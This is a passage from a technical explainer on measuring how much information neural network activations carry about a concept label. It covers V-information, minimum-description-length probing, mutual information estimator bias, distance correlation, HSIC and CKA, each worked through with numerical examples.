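Here H_V(Y | A) is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in V can approach when it sees the activation, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can approach without the activation. V must allow a probe to ignore its input, so the difference is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V is smaller but still includes a probe that always predicts the label's base rate, usable information is at most the mutual information and at least the bound from any single probe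 in V.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an intercepted message in code. The encrypted text has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal them, but a reader who can't break the code has almost no usable information. Decryption creates usable information, so usable information does not obey the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing adds no information but makes existing information easier to use. *Conditional probing* (2021) applies the same definition to probes on language models. A deeper layer can now score higher than the input, so it makes sense again to ask what a network's computation has achieved.

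Estimation also becomes easier. For linear probes with bounded weights and data, Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that halves when the number of examples quadruples.

The measure can also be computed for single inputs, where it can be negative if a model would have predicted better without the input (*Mecha-nudges for Machines*, 2026). For the detector and a well-calibrated probe, each hit scores +5.5 bits and each false alarm −0.84 bits.

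### What a linear reader misses

In exchange, a score of zero no longer implies independence. The usual linear probe is logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of activations plus a constant through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. With all weights at zero, the fitted probe always outputs the label's prevalence. As one weight moves away from zero, the cross-entropy initially changes at a rate proportional to minus the covariance between that activation and the label. If every covariance is zero, all these rates are zero, and because the cross-entropy is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, no change to the weights can reduce it. For a single component, the usable information of a logistic probe is therefore zero exactly when the component's correlation with the label is zero.

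| Activations available to the probe | Mutual information | Usable by a logistic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Topic component | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Signed component | 0.081 | 0 |
| One half of the hidden pair | 0 | 0 |
| Both halves | 0.081 | 0 |

A logistic probe extracts all the information in the detector and the topic component, because it can assign any two probabilities to two activation values. It extracts none from the signed component, whose correlation with the label was also zero, or from the hidden pair, even when given both halves. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear regression with a fixed error variance, usable information equals the variance in the label that the regression explains. With one component, this is the squared correlation multiplied by the label's variance.

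A probe that can take absolute values fully recovers the signed component, and a probe that can multiply two activations recovers the hidden pair. Any claim about usable information therefore has to specify which probes are allowed.

### Paying for the probe's complexity

Another option is to allow complex probes but penalize their complexity. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice knows the activations and the labels, while Bob knows only the activations. Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to shorten the message, but Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the bits needed to describe it count towards the total.

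Voita and Titov compute the total in two ways. The variational code includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, while the online code avoids sending the weights. In the online code, Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed, both sides train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. If a probe can learn a pattern from few examples, the message starts getting shorter in the early blocks. On average, using the activations cannot shorten the message by more than the mutual information, compared with a code that ignores them.

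Counting the bits needed to describe the probe deals with the lookup table. Sending the running example's labels without any activations takes about 808 bits. Suppose a neuron gives every text its own activation, in no useful order. A table that identifies the 100 texts with the concept takes about 800 bits to describe, which cancels nearly the whole saving. The detector needs only two probabilities, which take perhaps ten bits to describe, and saves more than 400 bits. Jerdee and colleagues similarly correct mutual information by counting the bits needed to send the table of counts. When the true groups are equal in size, this correction lowers the score for putting every object in its own group from the maximum to zero.

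Voita and Titov trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an earlier language model, and compared this with predicting tags assigned at random to each word (a control task). On the word-embedding layer, a probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Description length, measured with the online code, gave the more sensible result that the real tags were easier to extract, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random tags. Across ten probe sizes and depths, accuracy on that layer was higher for the random tags in eight cases, but their description length was never shorter. Voita and Titov also replaced the weights above the embeddings with random ones. Accuracy from the first layer above the embeddings fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code grew by half, from 192 to 294 kilobits. Description length thus separates a trained network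 from a random one, whereas Pimentel and colleagues argue that both contain equal information.

Voita and Titov report compression relative to a code that treats all labels as equally likely, which would use 10,000 bits on the running example. Because the concept is rare, a code based on its prevalence alone needs only 808 bits. That is more than twelvefold compression without using the component, so 808 is the fairer baseline. Rarity also matters for the online code, which starts with very small blocks. On their schedule, the first four blocks would cover 80 texts, which on average contain less than one example of the concept, and the code length for the next few blocks would depend heavily on how the probe handles a label it has never seen.

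## Bias in mutual information estimators

The detector's mutual information of 0.042 bits came from exact proportions. A researcher with a sample of texts has to estimate it, and the most common method can return more than half that value for a component that is independent of the concept.

### Counting in bins

The method sorts the activations into bins, counts the texts with each combination of bin and label, and puts the observed shares into the formula for mutual information as if they were the true probabilities. Statisticians call the result a plug-in estimate.

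Putting different activations into one bin can only lose information, so it can lower the mutual information estimate. Chance associations in the sample raise the estimate, as they do for any measure that cannot go below zero.

The size of this upward error follows from how chance affects entropy. Consider one cell of the table with true probability p. Its observed share averages p over many samples of N texts, with a variance of p(1−p)/N. The cell contributes −p ln p to the entropy, a curve that bends downward with second derivative −1/p. Fluctuations around p therefore lower the average contribution by about

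½ × (1/p) × p(1−p)/N = (1−p)/(2N) nats

Over m cells, whose probabilities sum to 1, the entropy estimate is too low by (m−1)/(2N). Mutual information equals H(A) + H(Y) − H(A, Y), where H(A, Y) is the entropy of the combinations. With B bins and C classes, there are BC combinations, so the last term is too low by (BC−1)/(2N), which outweighs the errors in the first two. The difference is (B−1)(C−1)/(2N) nats, or in bits:

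bias ≈ (bins − 1)(classes − 1) / (2N ln 2)

With 50 bins, a binary label and 1,000 texts, the bias is 0.035 bits, nearly as large as the detector's true mutual information of 0.042 bits. A component that takes only two values fills only two bins, so its bias is 0.0007 bits. When a researcher ranks components by estimated information, the bias moves components with many different activation values ahead of sparse ones.

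There is no general rule for choosing the number of bins. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, simulated samples of 10,000 pairs of a three-valued label and a continuous variable. The most accurate estimates came from bins of about 100 points when the variable followed square-shaped distributions and about 600 when it followed bell curves. The estimate equals the label's entropy when each bin holds one point, and it is zero when one bin holds all the points. Some bin size between these extremes gives the correct value, but finding that size requires already knowing the true mutual information.

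### Rare concepts

The bias formula assumes that every cell's count stays close to its expected value. If 10 of 1,000 texts contain the concept and each of 50 bins holds 20 texts, a bin contains 0.2 texts with the concept on average. But the actual count is usually 0 and sometimes 1, which is five times the average. The table compares the formula with the average estimate for a component that is independent of the concept, so the true mutual information is zero in every row.

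| Texts | Texts with the concept | Bias by the formula (bits) | Average estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.071 | 0.035 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.177 | 0.049 |

In the last row, the formula gives more than twice the label's entropy of 0.081 bits, although no plug-in estimate can exceed that entropy. Subtracting the formula's value would give a negative number in each of the last three rows.

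The Miller–Madow correction, from the 1950s, uses the number of occupied cells in place of the number of possible ones. It adds (occupied cells − 1)/(2N) nats to each of the three entropy estimates. For the balanced sample of 1,000 texts, nearly all 100 cells are occupied, and the correction removes almost all of the bias. When only ten texts contain the concept, about 41 of the 100 cells are empty. The correction removes only 0.006 of the 0.025 bits of bias, and the remaining 0.019 bits are almost half of the detector's true mutual information with the concept. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, note that such first-order corrections are often insufficient and that the full series of corrections diverges.

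Liam Paninski's 2003 analysis of entropy estimation explains why a better correction can't fully remove the bias. The expected value of any estimator computed from N texts is a polynomial in the cell probabilities. Entropy is not a polynomial, so no estimator is unbiased for every distribution. Paninski also showed that the bias can persist with unlimited data if the number of bins grows too. In the running example, with ten times as many texts and ten times as many bins, the estimated mutual information for an independent component would still be about 0.025 bits. The estimates would vary less between samples, however, so an ordinary confidence interval would narrow around the wrong value. Researchers can still measure the bias for a particular component and sample by shuffling the labels, as in a permutation test.

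### Nearest neighbours

Another family of estimators adapts the resolution to the data, so that it is finer where points are dense. The version by Kraskov and colleagues is the standard one for two continuous variables, x and y. For each of the N points, it has three steps:

1. Find the point's k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two points is the larger of their differences in x and in y.
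2. Count the points that are closer than this distance in x alone, n_x, and in y alone, n_y.
3. Compute ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(n_x + 1) − ψ(n_y + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

The estimate is the average over all points, in nats. When the variables are closely related, few points are near in x without also being near in y, so both counts are small and the estimate is large.

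In every simulation with independent variables, Kraskov and colleagues' nearest-neighbor estimator averaged zero to within statistical error. They conjectured that this always holds but had no proof. The average can be zero because individual estimates can be negative, unlike plug-in estimates. For correlated Gaussian variables, the errors were about a tenth of those from the best earlier method, which used adaptive bins, except in very large samples. Using a small number of neighbors, k, gives fine resolution but noisy estimates. Kraskov and colleagues suggest a k of 2 to 4 for measuring the strength of dependence, and up to half the sample size for testing whether there is any.

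A concept label is discrete, so it has no useful nearest neighbours. Ross therefore measures distance only in the activation. For each text, the method finds the k-th nearest text with the same label, then counts how many texts of any label, m, lie within that distance. In Ross's illustration, a point's third-nearest neighbour with the same label is its sixth-nearest overall, so k is 3 and m is 6. If N_y texts share the label, the text contributes

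ψ(N) − ψ(N_y) + ψ(k) − ψ(m)

If the label made no difference, texts with the same label would make up about the same share of the neighbourhood as of the whole sample, so k/m would be close to N_y/N and the terms would cancel. If texts with the same label cluster together, m is smaller and the contribution is positive.

In the simulations, a low k worked consistently, while no single bin size suited both shapes of distribution. Rare concepts remain difficult. If only ten texts contain the concept, the three nearest neighbours of any one of them make up a third of the other nine, so the method averages over a large part of the distribution it is supposed to resolve.

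### Exact zeros

Nearest-neighbour formulas assume that no two activations are equal, but a sparse autoencoder feature is exactly zero on most inputs. The detector's activation is zero on 9,821 of the 10,000 texts. For any of these texts that lacks the concept, the third-nearest neighbour is at distance zero, but so are all the other texts with zero activation, so k is 3 while m is 9,820. Without adjustment, Ross's formula would give an estimate of about −12 bits for the detector.

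Kraskov and colleagues recommend breaking ties in the data by adding random noise of about 10⁻¹⁰, which they found satisfactory in all cases. Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures*, are more sceptical. In one test, their result changed a lot when they raised the noise from 0.5 to 0.7. Both noise levels are large compared with the gaps of 1 between neighbouring values in their data, so the test is not strong evidence against adding tiny noise.

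Their own estimator handles ties by replacing k with the number of points that have exactly the same values whenever a point's k-th neighbour is at distance zero. For purely discrete data, the result is the plug-in estimate, and for a label and a continuous activation, it is Ross's estimate. On a mixture of a bell curve and a few repeated values, theirs was the only method tested whose error kept falling as the sample grew. It also did best when they set 15% of one variable's values to zero. A typical sparse feature is zero far more often, perhaps on 98% of inputs or more.

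A subtler problem arises when only a few texts share a combination of values. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts in a sample contain the concept, and the detector misses two of them. If the label and the activation are both coded as 0 or 1, each missed text exactly matches only the other missed text, and the other 998 are tied at distance 1. With k set to 3, the method of Gao and colleagues keeps the 3 but counts all the tied texts in n_x and n_y. The two missed texts alone lower the estimate by about 0.013 bits, nearly a third of the true mutual information.

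Mesner and Shalizi (2019), in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables*, identified this downward bias and corrected it by including every tied point in k as well. In the example, this leaves an upward error of about 0.005 bits. Their estimator also covers conditional mutual information, the information that two variables share once a third is known. This is useful for the topic component, which carries no information about the concept once the subject of the text is known. When a feature has many zeros and the label is binary, a simple table with a separate bin for exact zeros avoids most of these complications.

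### Gaussian copulas

For two variables that jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, mutual information depends only on their correlation ρ:

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

A Gaussian copula estimator replaces each value of a variable with its rank, converts the ranks to the corresponding points on a bell curve, and then applies the formula for mutual information between Gaussian variables. This takes little more than a sort and a correlation, which makes the estimator attractive for screening many components.

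Transformations that preserve order do not change ranks. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, found that a linear Gaussian estimate without the ranking step was exact on bell-shaped data but failed once they cubed one of the variables. Ranking would undo the cubing, but like Spearman correlation, it would not help when one variable is the square of the other. The rank-based method therefore tends to underestimate mutual information by the part of the dependence that the correlation misses.

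With a discrete label, one can fit a separate bell curve to the transformed activations of each class and compare the curves' entropies with that of the whole sample. This allows the classes to differ in spread as well as in average. If a researcher breaks the signed component's ties at random, its activations on texts with the concept move to the two extremes of the curve. Comparing only averages then detects no information, while allowing separate spreads recovers 0.040 of the 0.081 bits. The estimator misses the rest because it fits one wide bell curve to two separate clusters.

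### Neural estimators

Neural estimators train a network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. The Mutual Information Neural Estimator, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in *MINE* (2018), uses an inequality by Donsker and Varadhan:

I(X; Y) ≥ average of T(x, y) over real pairs − ln(average of e^T(x, y) over mismatched pairs)

The network T outputs one number for each pair, and shuffling one of the two lists produces the mismatched pairs. Training adjusts T to maximise the right-hand side, which can never exceed the mutual information if the averages are the true ones. The right-hand side can exceed it when the averages come from a finite sample, partly because the network memorises its training pairs and partly because noise in an average raises the expected value of minus its logarithm.

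InfoNCE, another method from 2018, takes a batch of K real pairs and turns the task into multiple choice. For each x, the network scores all K values of y, and the estimate is

average of log₂[ K × e^T(x, its own y) / sum of e^T(x, y) over all K values of y ]

An InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed log₂ K bits, where K is the number of pairs in a batch, so the limit is 7 bits for a batch of 128. InfoNCE averages the logarithm of K times a fraction, and the fraction is at most 1 because its numerator is one of the positive terms summed in its denominator. InfoNCE varies less from run to run than MINE, but it would need batches of about a million pairs to measure 20 bits.

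The limit never matters for a binary label, because the label carries at most 1 bit. Rare concepts are a bigger problem. At 1% prevalence, more than a quarter of random batches of 128 texts would contain no example of the concept, so the network would learn nothing about it from those batches.

### What a sample can guarantee

InfoNCE's limit comes from its formula, but McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that a similar limit applies to any method that reliably gives a lower bound on mutual information. Suppose a method computes a number from N samples that, for every distribution, is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. Then for N of at least 50 and any distribution, the number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%. For 1,000 samples, this limit is about 27 bits.

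The proof relies on rare events that a sample can miss. McAllester and Stratos first consider the simpler problem of putting a lower bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a known distribution P and an unknown distribution Q, given N samples from Q. Let Q′ be a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The divergence between P and Q′ is at most ln N, since Q′ gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under P. With probability at least 1/4, N draws from Q′ include none from P, and the sample then looks exactly like one from Q. A method that is reliable for Q′ therefore can't often report more than ln N for Q. For mutual information, the proof replaces a distribution's rare outcomes with a limited number of equally likely ones. The new distribution has low entropy, but a sample of size N is unlikely to reveal the change.

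This result contradicted a theorem in *MINE*, under which a moderate number of samples was enough for accurate estimates. McAllester and Stratos traced the conflict to an error in the theorem's proof. The proof applied an inequality for bounded variables to the exponential of the network's output without accounting for the exponential's much larger range. Their limit applies only to guaranteed lower bounds that assume nothing about the distribution. An estimate without a guarantee may exceed the limit and still be accurate.

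### Checking an estimate with smaller samples

Abdelaleem and colleagues propose a protocol for deciding when to trust a neural network's estimate of mutual information. They train the network while tracking its estimate on held-out data, stop where that estimate peaks, and report the estimate on the training data at that point. They do this for the full dataset and for random divisions of it into 2 to 10 equal parts. If the average estimate changes linearly with the number of parts, they extend the line back to zero parts, which corresponds to unlimited data. Otherwise, they report that the estimation failed.

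In one test, random networks transformed 10 hidden variables into pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits. The protocol recovered nearly the exact value from 256 pairs because the underlying dependence was simple. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 hidden variables, the protocol recovered only part of the information from about 100,000 pairs, and with 500 hidden variables its estimate stayed far too low. On pairs of noisy images of handwritten digits that shared only the digit's identity, it gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs, compared with a true value of about 3.3.

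The same check works for binning. In a balanced sample, halving the number of texts roughly doubles the bias, so a straight line through the estimates extrapolates to nearly zero. At 1% prevalence, the average estimate for an independent component is 0.025 bits with 1,000 texts, 0.035 when the texts are split into two parts and 0.049 when they are split into five. A line through the first two values extrapolates to 0.016 bits instead of zero. But the third value is well below that line, and a researcher who saw this curvature would know not to extrapolate.

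### Cheap and costly estimators compared

Some recent estimators use diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from data. *MMG* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains one to restore a noisy x, both with and without access to y. Knowing y reduces the error, and the mutual information in nats is half the total reduction over all noise levels. Because the method subtracts one imperfectly estimated error from another, its result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

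Yu and colleagues' best variant succeeded on 39 of the 40 simulated tasks in a standard suite, and an earlier diffusion method called MINDE succeeded on 35. Every method trained on 100,000 samples. They then tested pairs of three-dimensional variables that shared between 10 and 15 nats of information. MINDE greatly underestimated the mutual information, and the variants that had done best on the 40 tasks also underestimated it. A different variant was the most accurate on two of the three types of data.

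These successes are weak evidence that the estimators would work for a single component and a rare concept. The smallest true values in the 40 tasks are about 0.2 nats (0.29 bits), seven times the detector's information. Yu and colleagues report results to one decimal place, which could hide an error of 0.05 nats (0.07 bits), and that is larger than the quantity a researcher would want to measure.

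Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, dispute the assumption that estimators that take more computation are better. They compared nearest-neighbour methods, classifier-style networks such as MINE and InfoNCE, and diffusion models. Some tests used simulated variables of one to three dimensions, with true mutual information from 0 to 10 nats. Others used real images, paired so that the true value was fixed in advance.

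No type of method was the most accurate in every setting. In low dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than MINE and InfoNCE and needed much less computation. Diffusion models did best when dimensionality and mutual information were both high, but they were the worst with small samples, where they tended to overestimate. Some of the charts show the most accurate estimate within each family, which a researcher could not identify without knowing the true value.

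One of their image tests, which is closer to the present problem, reduced images to 16 numbers each and paired them so that they shared between 0 and 2.3 nats of information. Kraskov and colleagues' method was off by at most 0.01 nats, and MINE by at most 0.02. One version of MINDE was off by 0.07 to 0.23 nats, and the other by more than 4 nats even when the images shared no information. Even an error of 0.07 nats, or 0.10 bits, is larger than the entropy of the running example's label. On the uncompressed digit images, however, the nearest-neighbour methods did not finish within the time limit.

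Foresti and colleagues found that the method of Kraskov and colleagues worked best with k = 1. This doesn't contradict the advice to use a large k near independence, because Foresti and colleagues averaged over mutual information values as high as 10 nats, where fine resolution matters most.

### Small values and large ones

For a single component and a binary label, bias near zero and the small number of texts with the concept matter much more than the limits on estimating large mutual information values, which almost never apply. The bias can make a component that is independent of the label look informative. No choice of estimator can change the number of texts with the concept.

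Foresti and colleagues describe a general form of the second problem. Mutual information is an average over individual cases, and if those cases vary a lot, a sample average is unreliable even when each case's value is known exactly. For the detector, each hit contributes about 5.5 bits, but hits occur on only 0.8% of texts, and most other texts contribute almost nothing. The standard deviation is about 0.5 bits per text. With a random sample of 1,000 texts, the standard error is 0.016 bits, more than a third of the true value of 0.042 bits. Reducing it to a tenth of the true value would take about 15,000 texts. A researcher can reach that precision with fewer texts by collecting extra examples of the concept and reweighting the counts to match its real prevalence.

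For a whole layer, the number of dimensions becomes a problem before the amount of information does. Sorting the activations of just ten neurons into ten bins each creates ten billion cells. Abdelaleem and colleagues put the practical limit of traditional methods at around ten dimensions in total. For a binary label, a probe tested on held-out texts is usually the better choice, since it gives a lower bound on the mutual information without estimating the layer's full distribution.

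Estimators again fail at large values when the concept has many possible values, such as which of 1,000 equally common subjects a text is about. That label carries about 10 bits, but InfoNCE with batches of 128 could never recover more than 7. Small samples also inflate estimates far more when there are many labels. With 100 equally common labels, 50 bins and 1,000 texts, a component independent of the label would appear to carry about 2.5 bits about it. Estimators based on diffusion models can reach much higher values, but their estimates depend on features of the data that don't affect the true mutual information. Foresti and colleagues tested one of them, MINDE, on two 64-dimensional variables that shared 128 nats. It recovered about 100 nats from bell-shaped data, but only about 50 after they converted each coordinate to a uniform distribution, which leaves the mutual information unchanged.

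## Distance correlation and kernel measures

Mutual information does not depend on the distance between activations, so estimating it requires bins, neighbours or a trained network to determine which activations count as similar. Distance correlation and kernel measures use distances or similarities directly. Both can detect the signed component without estimating a probability distribution.

### Distance correlation step by step

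Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, start from pairs of texts. If a component and a concept are related, the distance between two texts' activations should be related to the distance between their labels. The calculation has four steps:

1. For every pair of texts, including each text paired with itself, take the absolute difference between the activations and the absolute difference between the labels. This gives two square tables of distances.
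2. Centre each table. From every entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table.
3. Multiply each entry of one centred table by the matching entry of the other, and average the products. The result is the squared distance covariance.
4. Repeat step 3 with each table multiplied by itself, which gives a squared distance variance for the activations and another for the labels. Divide the squared distance covariance by the square root of their product, then take the square root.

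Centring matters because a text with an unusual activation is far from every other text. After step 2, each entry shows only whether two texts are further apart than expected from their usual distances to other texts.

Four texts are enough for a worked example. Suppose their activations are +1, −1, 0 and 0, and the first two contain the concept, as with the signed component. Each table has 16 entries of four kinds:

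| Pair of texts | Entries | Activation distance | Centred | Label distance | Centred | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A text with the concept and itself | 2 | 0 | −1.25 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.625 |
| The two texts with the concept | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| One text with the concept, one without | 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Both without the concept | 4 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.125 |

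The 16 products add up to 2, so their mean, the squared distance covariance, is 0.125. The squared distance variances are 0.3125 for the activations and 0.25 for the labels. Dividing 0.125 by √(0.3125 × 0.25) gives 0.447. The distance correlation is the square root of this, 0.67. The Pearson correlation between activations and labels for the same four texts is 0.

Distance correlation lies between 0 and 1 and, like mutual information, has no sign. If both variables have finite averages, its true value is zero only when they are independent. Székely and colleagues prove this with characteristic functions. A variable's characteristic function is the average of e^(itX) at every frequency t, and it determines the variable's distribution. Two variables are independent exactly when their joint characteristic function equals the product of their separate ones. The squared distance covariance is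 the sum of the squared gap between these two functions over all frequencies, with positive weights, so it is zero only if the functions are equal.

For two jointly normal variables, the score is between 0.89 and 1 times the absolute Pearson correlation. Székely and colleagues show that a sample score of 1 means one variable is a copy of the other, apart from shifting, rescaling, rotating or reflecting it. It is not enough for one variable to determine the other. The signed component fails this condition because two texts that both contain the concept can have activations as far apart as +1 and −1.

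### From distances to kernels

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values, a and a′, are. The linear kernel is their product. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−(a − a′)²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005, follows the first three steps above with similarities in place of distances. If K is the table of similarities between activations, L the table for labels and H the matrix that does the centring, the estimate from n texts is

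HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

Some researchers divide by (n − 1)² instead, which makes little difference in a large sample.

Every kernel corresponds to a list of features computed from each value, and HSIC adds up the squared covariances between each feature of the activation and each feature of the label. The linear kernel's only feature is the value itself, so HSIC with two linear kernels is the squared ordinary covariance, which is zero for the signed component. The kernel (a × a′)² has the feature a², so it detects the signed component. But it would miss a component that is +1 on texts with the concept and −1 on all others, because the square is always 1.

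The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, enough to distinguish any two distributions. Kernels that can do this are called characteristic, and HSIC with characteristic kernels is zero only when the variables are independent. Da Veiga (2013), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures*, gives the Gaussian and Laplace kernels as suitable choices.

HSIC depends on the units of the activation unless the kernel adjusts for them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, popularised a rescaled version called centered kernel alignment (CKA), which lies between 0 and 1:

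CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested linear CKA on ten image networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one in the same position. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while linear HSIC, the same measure without rescaling, found it 22.2% of the time.

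### Two names for one family

Statisticians developed distance covariance and machine learning researchers developed HSIC, and for several years nobody knew exactly how the two were related. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, settled the question. They showed that every suitable kernel k generates a distance

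d(a, a′) = k(a, a) + k(a′, a′) − 2k(a, a′)

and that the squared distance covariance computed with such distances is exactly four times the HSIC of the kernels. The proof is short. The first two terms of the formula each depend on only one of the two values, so centring removes them. What remains is −2 times the centred kernel. Multiplying one such table by another gives a factor of 4.

The factor cancels in the rescaled versions, so squared distance correlation is CKA with a particular choice of kernels:

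| Kernel | Distance it generates |
|---|---|
| ½(\|a\| + \|a′\| − \|a − a′\|) | \|a − a′\|, as in ordinary distance correlation |
| Linear | (a − a′)² |
| Gaussian | 2 − 2exp(−(a − a′)²/2σ²), which levels off at 2 |

An earlier attempt to find the connection failed because it considered only kernels that depend on the difference between two values. The kernel in the first row also depends on each value's distance from zero.

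The second row shows why a linear kernel is not enough. Székely and colleagues had already considered raising the distances to a power. With any exponent strictly between 0 and 2, the score is zero only when the variables are independent, but with an exponent of exactly 2, it is the absolute Pearson correlation.

### What the scores become for a 0/1 label

With a 0/1 label, the centred label distance between two texts is −2(y − p)(y′ − p), where p is the prevalence. The factor y − p equals 1 − p for a text with the concept and −p for a text without it. Each row of this table adds up to zero, so centring the activation distances as well makes no difference to the average product. A share p² of pairs have the concept in both texts, and their label factors multiply to (1 − p)². For pairs without the concept, the share is (1 − p)² and the factors multiply to p². Mixed pairs make up 2p(1 − p)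 of the total, with a product of −p(1 − p). The same quantity, p²(1 − p)², therefore appears in all three terms:

squared distance covariance = 2p²(1 − p)² × (2D₁₀ − D₁₁ − D₀₀)

D₁₀ is the average distance between an activation with the concept and one without it, and D₁₁ and D₀₀ are the average distances within the two groups. The expression in brackets is the energy distance, which is large when the groups are far apart compared with their own spread. *Universally Consistent K-Sample Tests via Dependence Measures* (2019) proves the same identity for samples and points out that the two quantities must give the same result in a permutation test.

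For a single component, the energy distance is also twice the squared gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions, integrated over all activation values, so it is zero only if the distributions are identical. HSIC has the same form. With a linear kernel on the label, it equals p²(1 − p)² times a squared kernel distance between the groups, K₁₁ + K₀₀ − 2K₁₀, where each K is an average similarity. Any other kernel that distinguishes the two labels changes this only by a constant factor, so for a 0/1 label only the choice of activation kernel matters.

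Neither unnormalised score is suitable for comparing concepts of different prevalence. The detector's energy distance is 2 × 0.79² = 1.25 in any mix of texts, but its squared distance covariance falls about 640-fold, from 0.156 when half the texts contain the concept to 0.00024 when 1% do. Da Veiga describes a label kernel that reduces the problem. It assigns two texts with the same label a similarity of 1 divided by the number of texts with that label, and texts with different labels a similarity of 0. HSIC then varies with p(1 − p) instead of its square, so it falls only about 25-fold. *Estimating Feature-Label Dependence Using Gini Distance Statistics* (2019) also notes that the energy distance depends on units, since it doubles when all the activations are doubled.

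Normalising removes the dependence on units and one of the two factors of p(1 − p):

squared distance correlation = p(1 − p) × energy distance / √(squared distance variance of the activation)

If the activation is also 0 or 1, the absolute difference between two activations equals its own square. Exponents 1 and 2 then give the same result, so distance correlation equals the absolute Pearson correlation. CKA equals its square whatever the kernel, provided the kernel distinguishes 0 from 1. These measures therefore contribute nothing new for a component that either fires or stays silent. They can differ from correlation only for graded or signed activations, or for several components taken together:

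| Score at 1% prevalence | Detector | Topic component | Signed component | Hidden pair, both units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| CKA, linear kernel | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.005 |

Distance correlation includes a final square root that CKA lacks. Without it, the signed component's 0.84 would be 0.70.

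In a balanced set, the signed component's distance correlation falls to 0.67, the value from the four texts above. The sign of its activation is unrelated to the label but accounts for more of the component's variation when the concept is common. The score stays below 1 at every prevalence, even though the activation always determines the label.

The hidden pair is the XOR gate, a standard example in this literature. *Measuring Dependence with Matrix-based Entropy Functional* (Yu, Alesiani and colleagues, 2021) uses it to show how measures that take two variables at a time can mislead. Distance correlation accepts variables with any number of dimensions, so a researcher can treat the two units as one two-dimensional variable. The score is then above zero, but only 0.09, because the coin flip causes most of the distance between texts. In a balanced set it would be 0.53. A researcher would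 also have to know which two units to combine, and a layer of 4,096 neurons has more than eight million pairs.

### Graded activations

The main advantage of distance correlation over mutual information is that small differences between activations have small effects on it. Slight, unrelated variation in firing strength inflated the mutual information of the detector and the topic component, but their distance correlations stay at 0.59 and 0.30, respectively. A neuron that gives every text a different activation, in no useful order, would typically have a distance correlation of about 0.01 in 10,000 texts, the level expected by chance.

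Unlike mutual information, the score depends on the scale of measurement, so it changes if a researcher cubes every activation. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the sizes of the activations mean anything in the network.

Ordinary distance correlation is also much less affected by rare outliers than Pearson correlation is. The single activation of 20 that cut the detector's Pearson correlation to 0.41 or 0.33 leaves its distance correlation at 0.59. Linear CKA, which is the square of the Pearson correlation, drops from 0.35 to 0.17 or 0.11. Distance correlation is less affected because an extreme value adds to the ordinary variance in proportion to its frequency, but to the squared distance variance roughly in proportion to the square of its frequency, which is tiny for one text in 10,000.

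Rare concepts still limit how high distance correlation can go, as they do for Pearson correlation. If activations are normally distributed and the component ranks every text with the concept above every text without it, distance correlation is 0.86 when half the texts contain the concept and 0.25 when 1% do.

Da Veiga's experiments show how these measures behave on graded variables outside neural networks. The task was to find which inputs of a simulation affect its output. One test function was

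output = sin(X₁) + 5sin²(X₂) + 0.1X₃⁴ sin(X₁)

The third input changes how widely the output varies but not its average, much as the concept does with the signed component. The standard index, which compares averages, was negligible for this input. Distance correlation and HSIC both detected its effect from 200 runs, while a more elaborate index based on variance needed 600. Da Veiga then replaced the output with a 0/1 label for whether it exceeded 10, which is similar to a concept label. With this label, HSIC ranked the third input above the other two.

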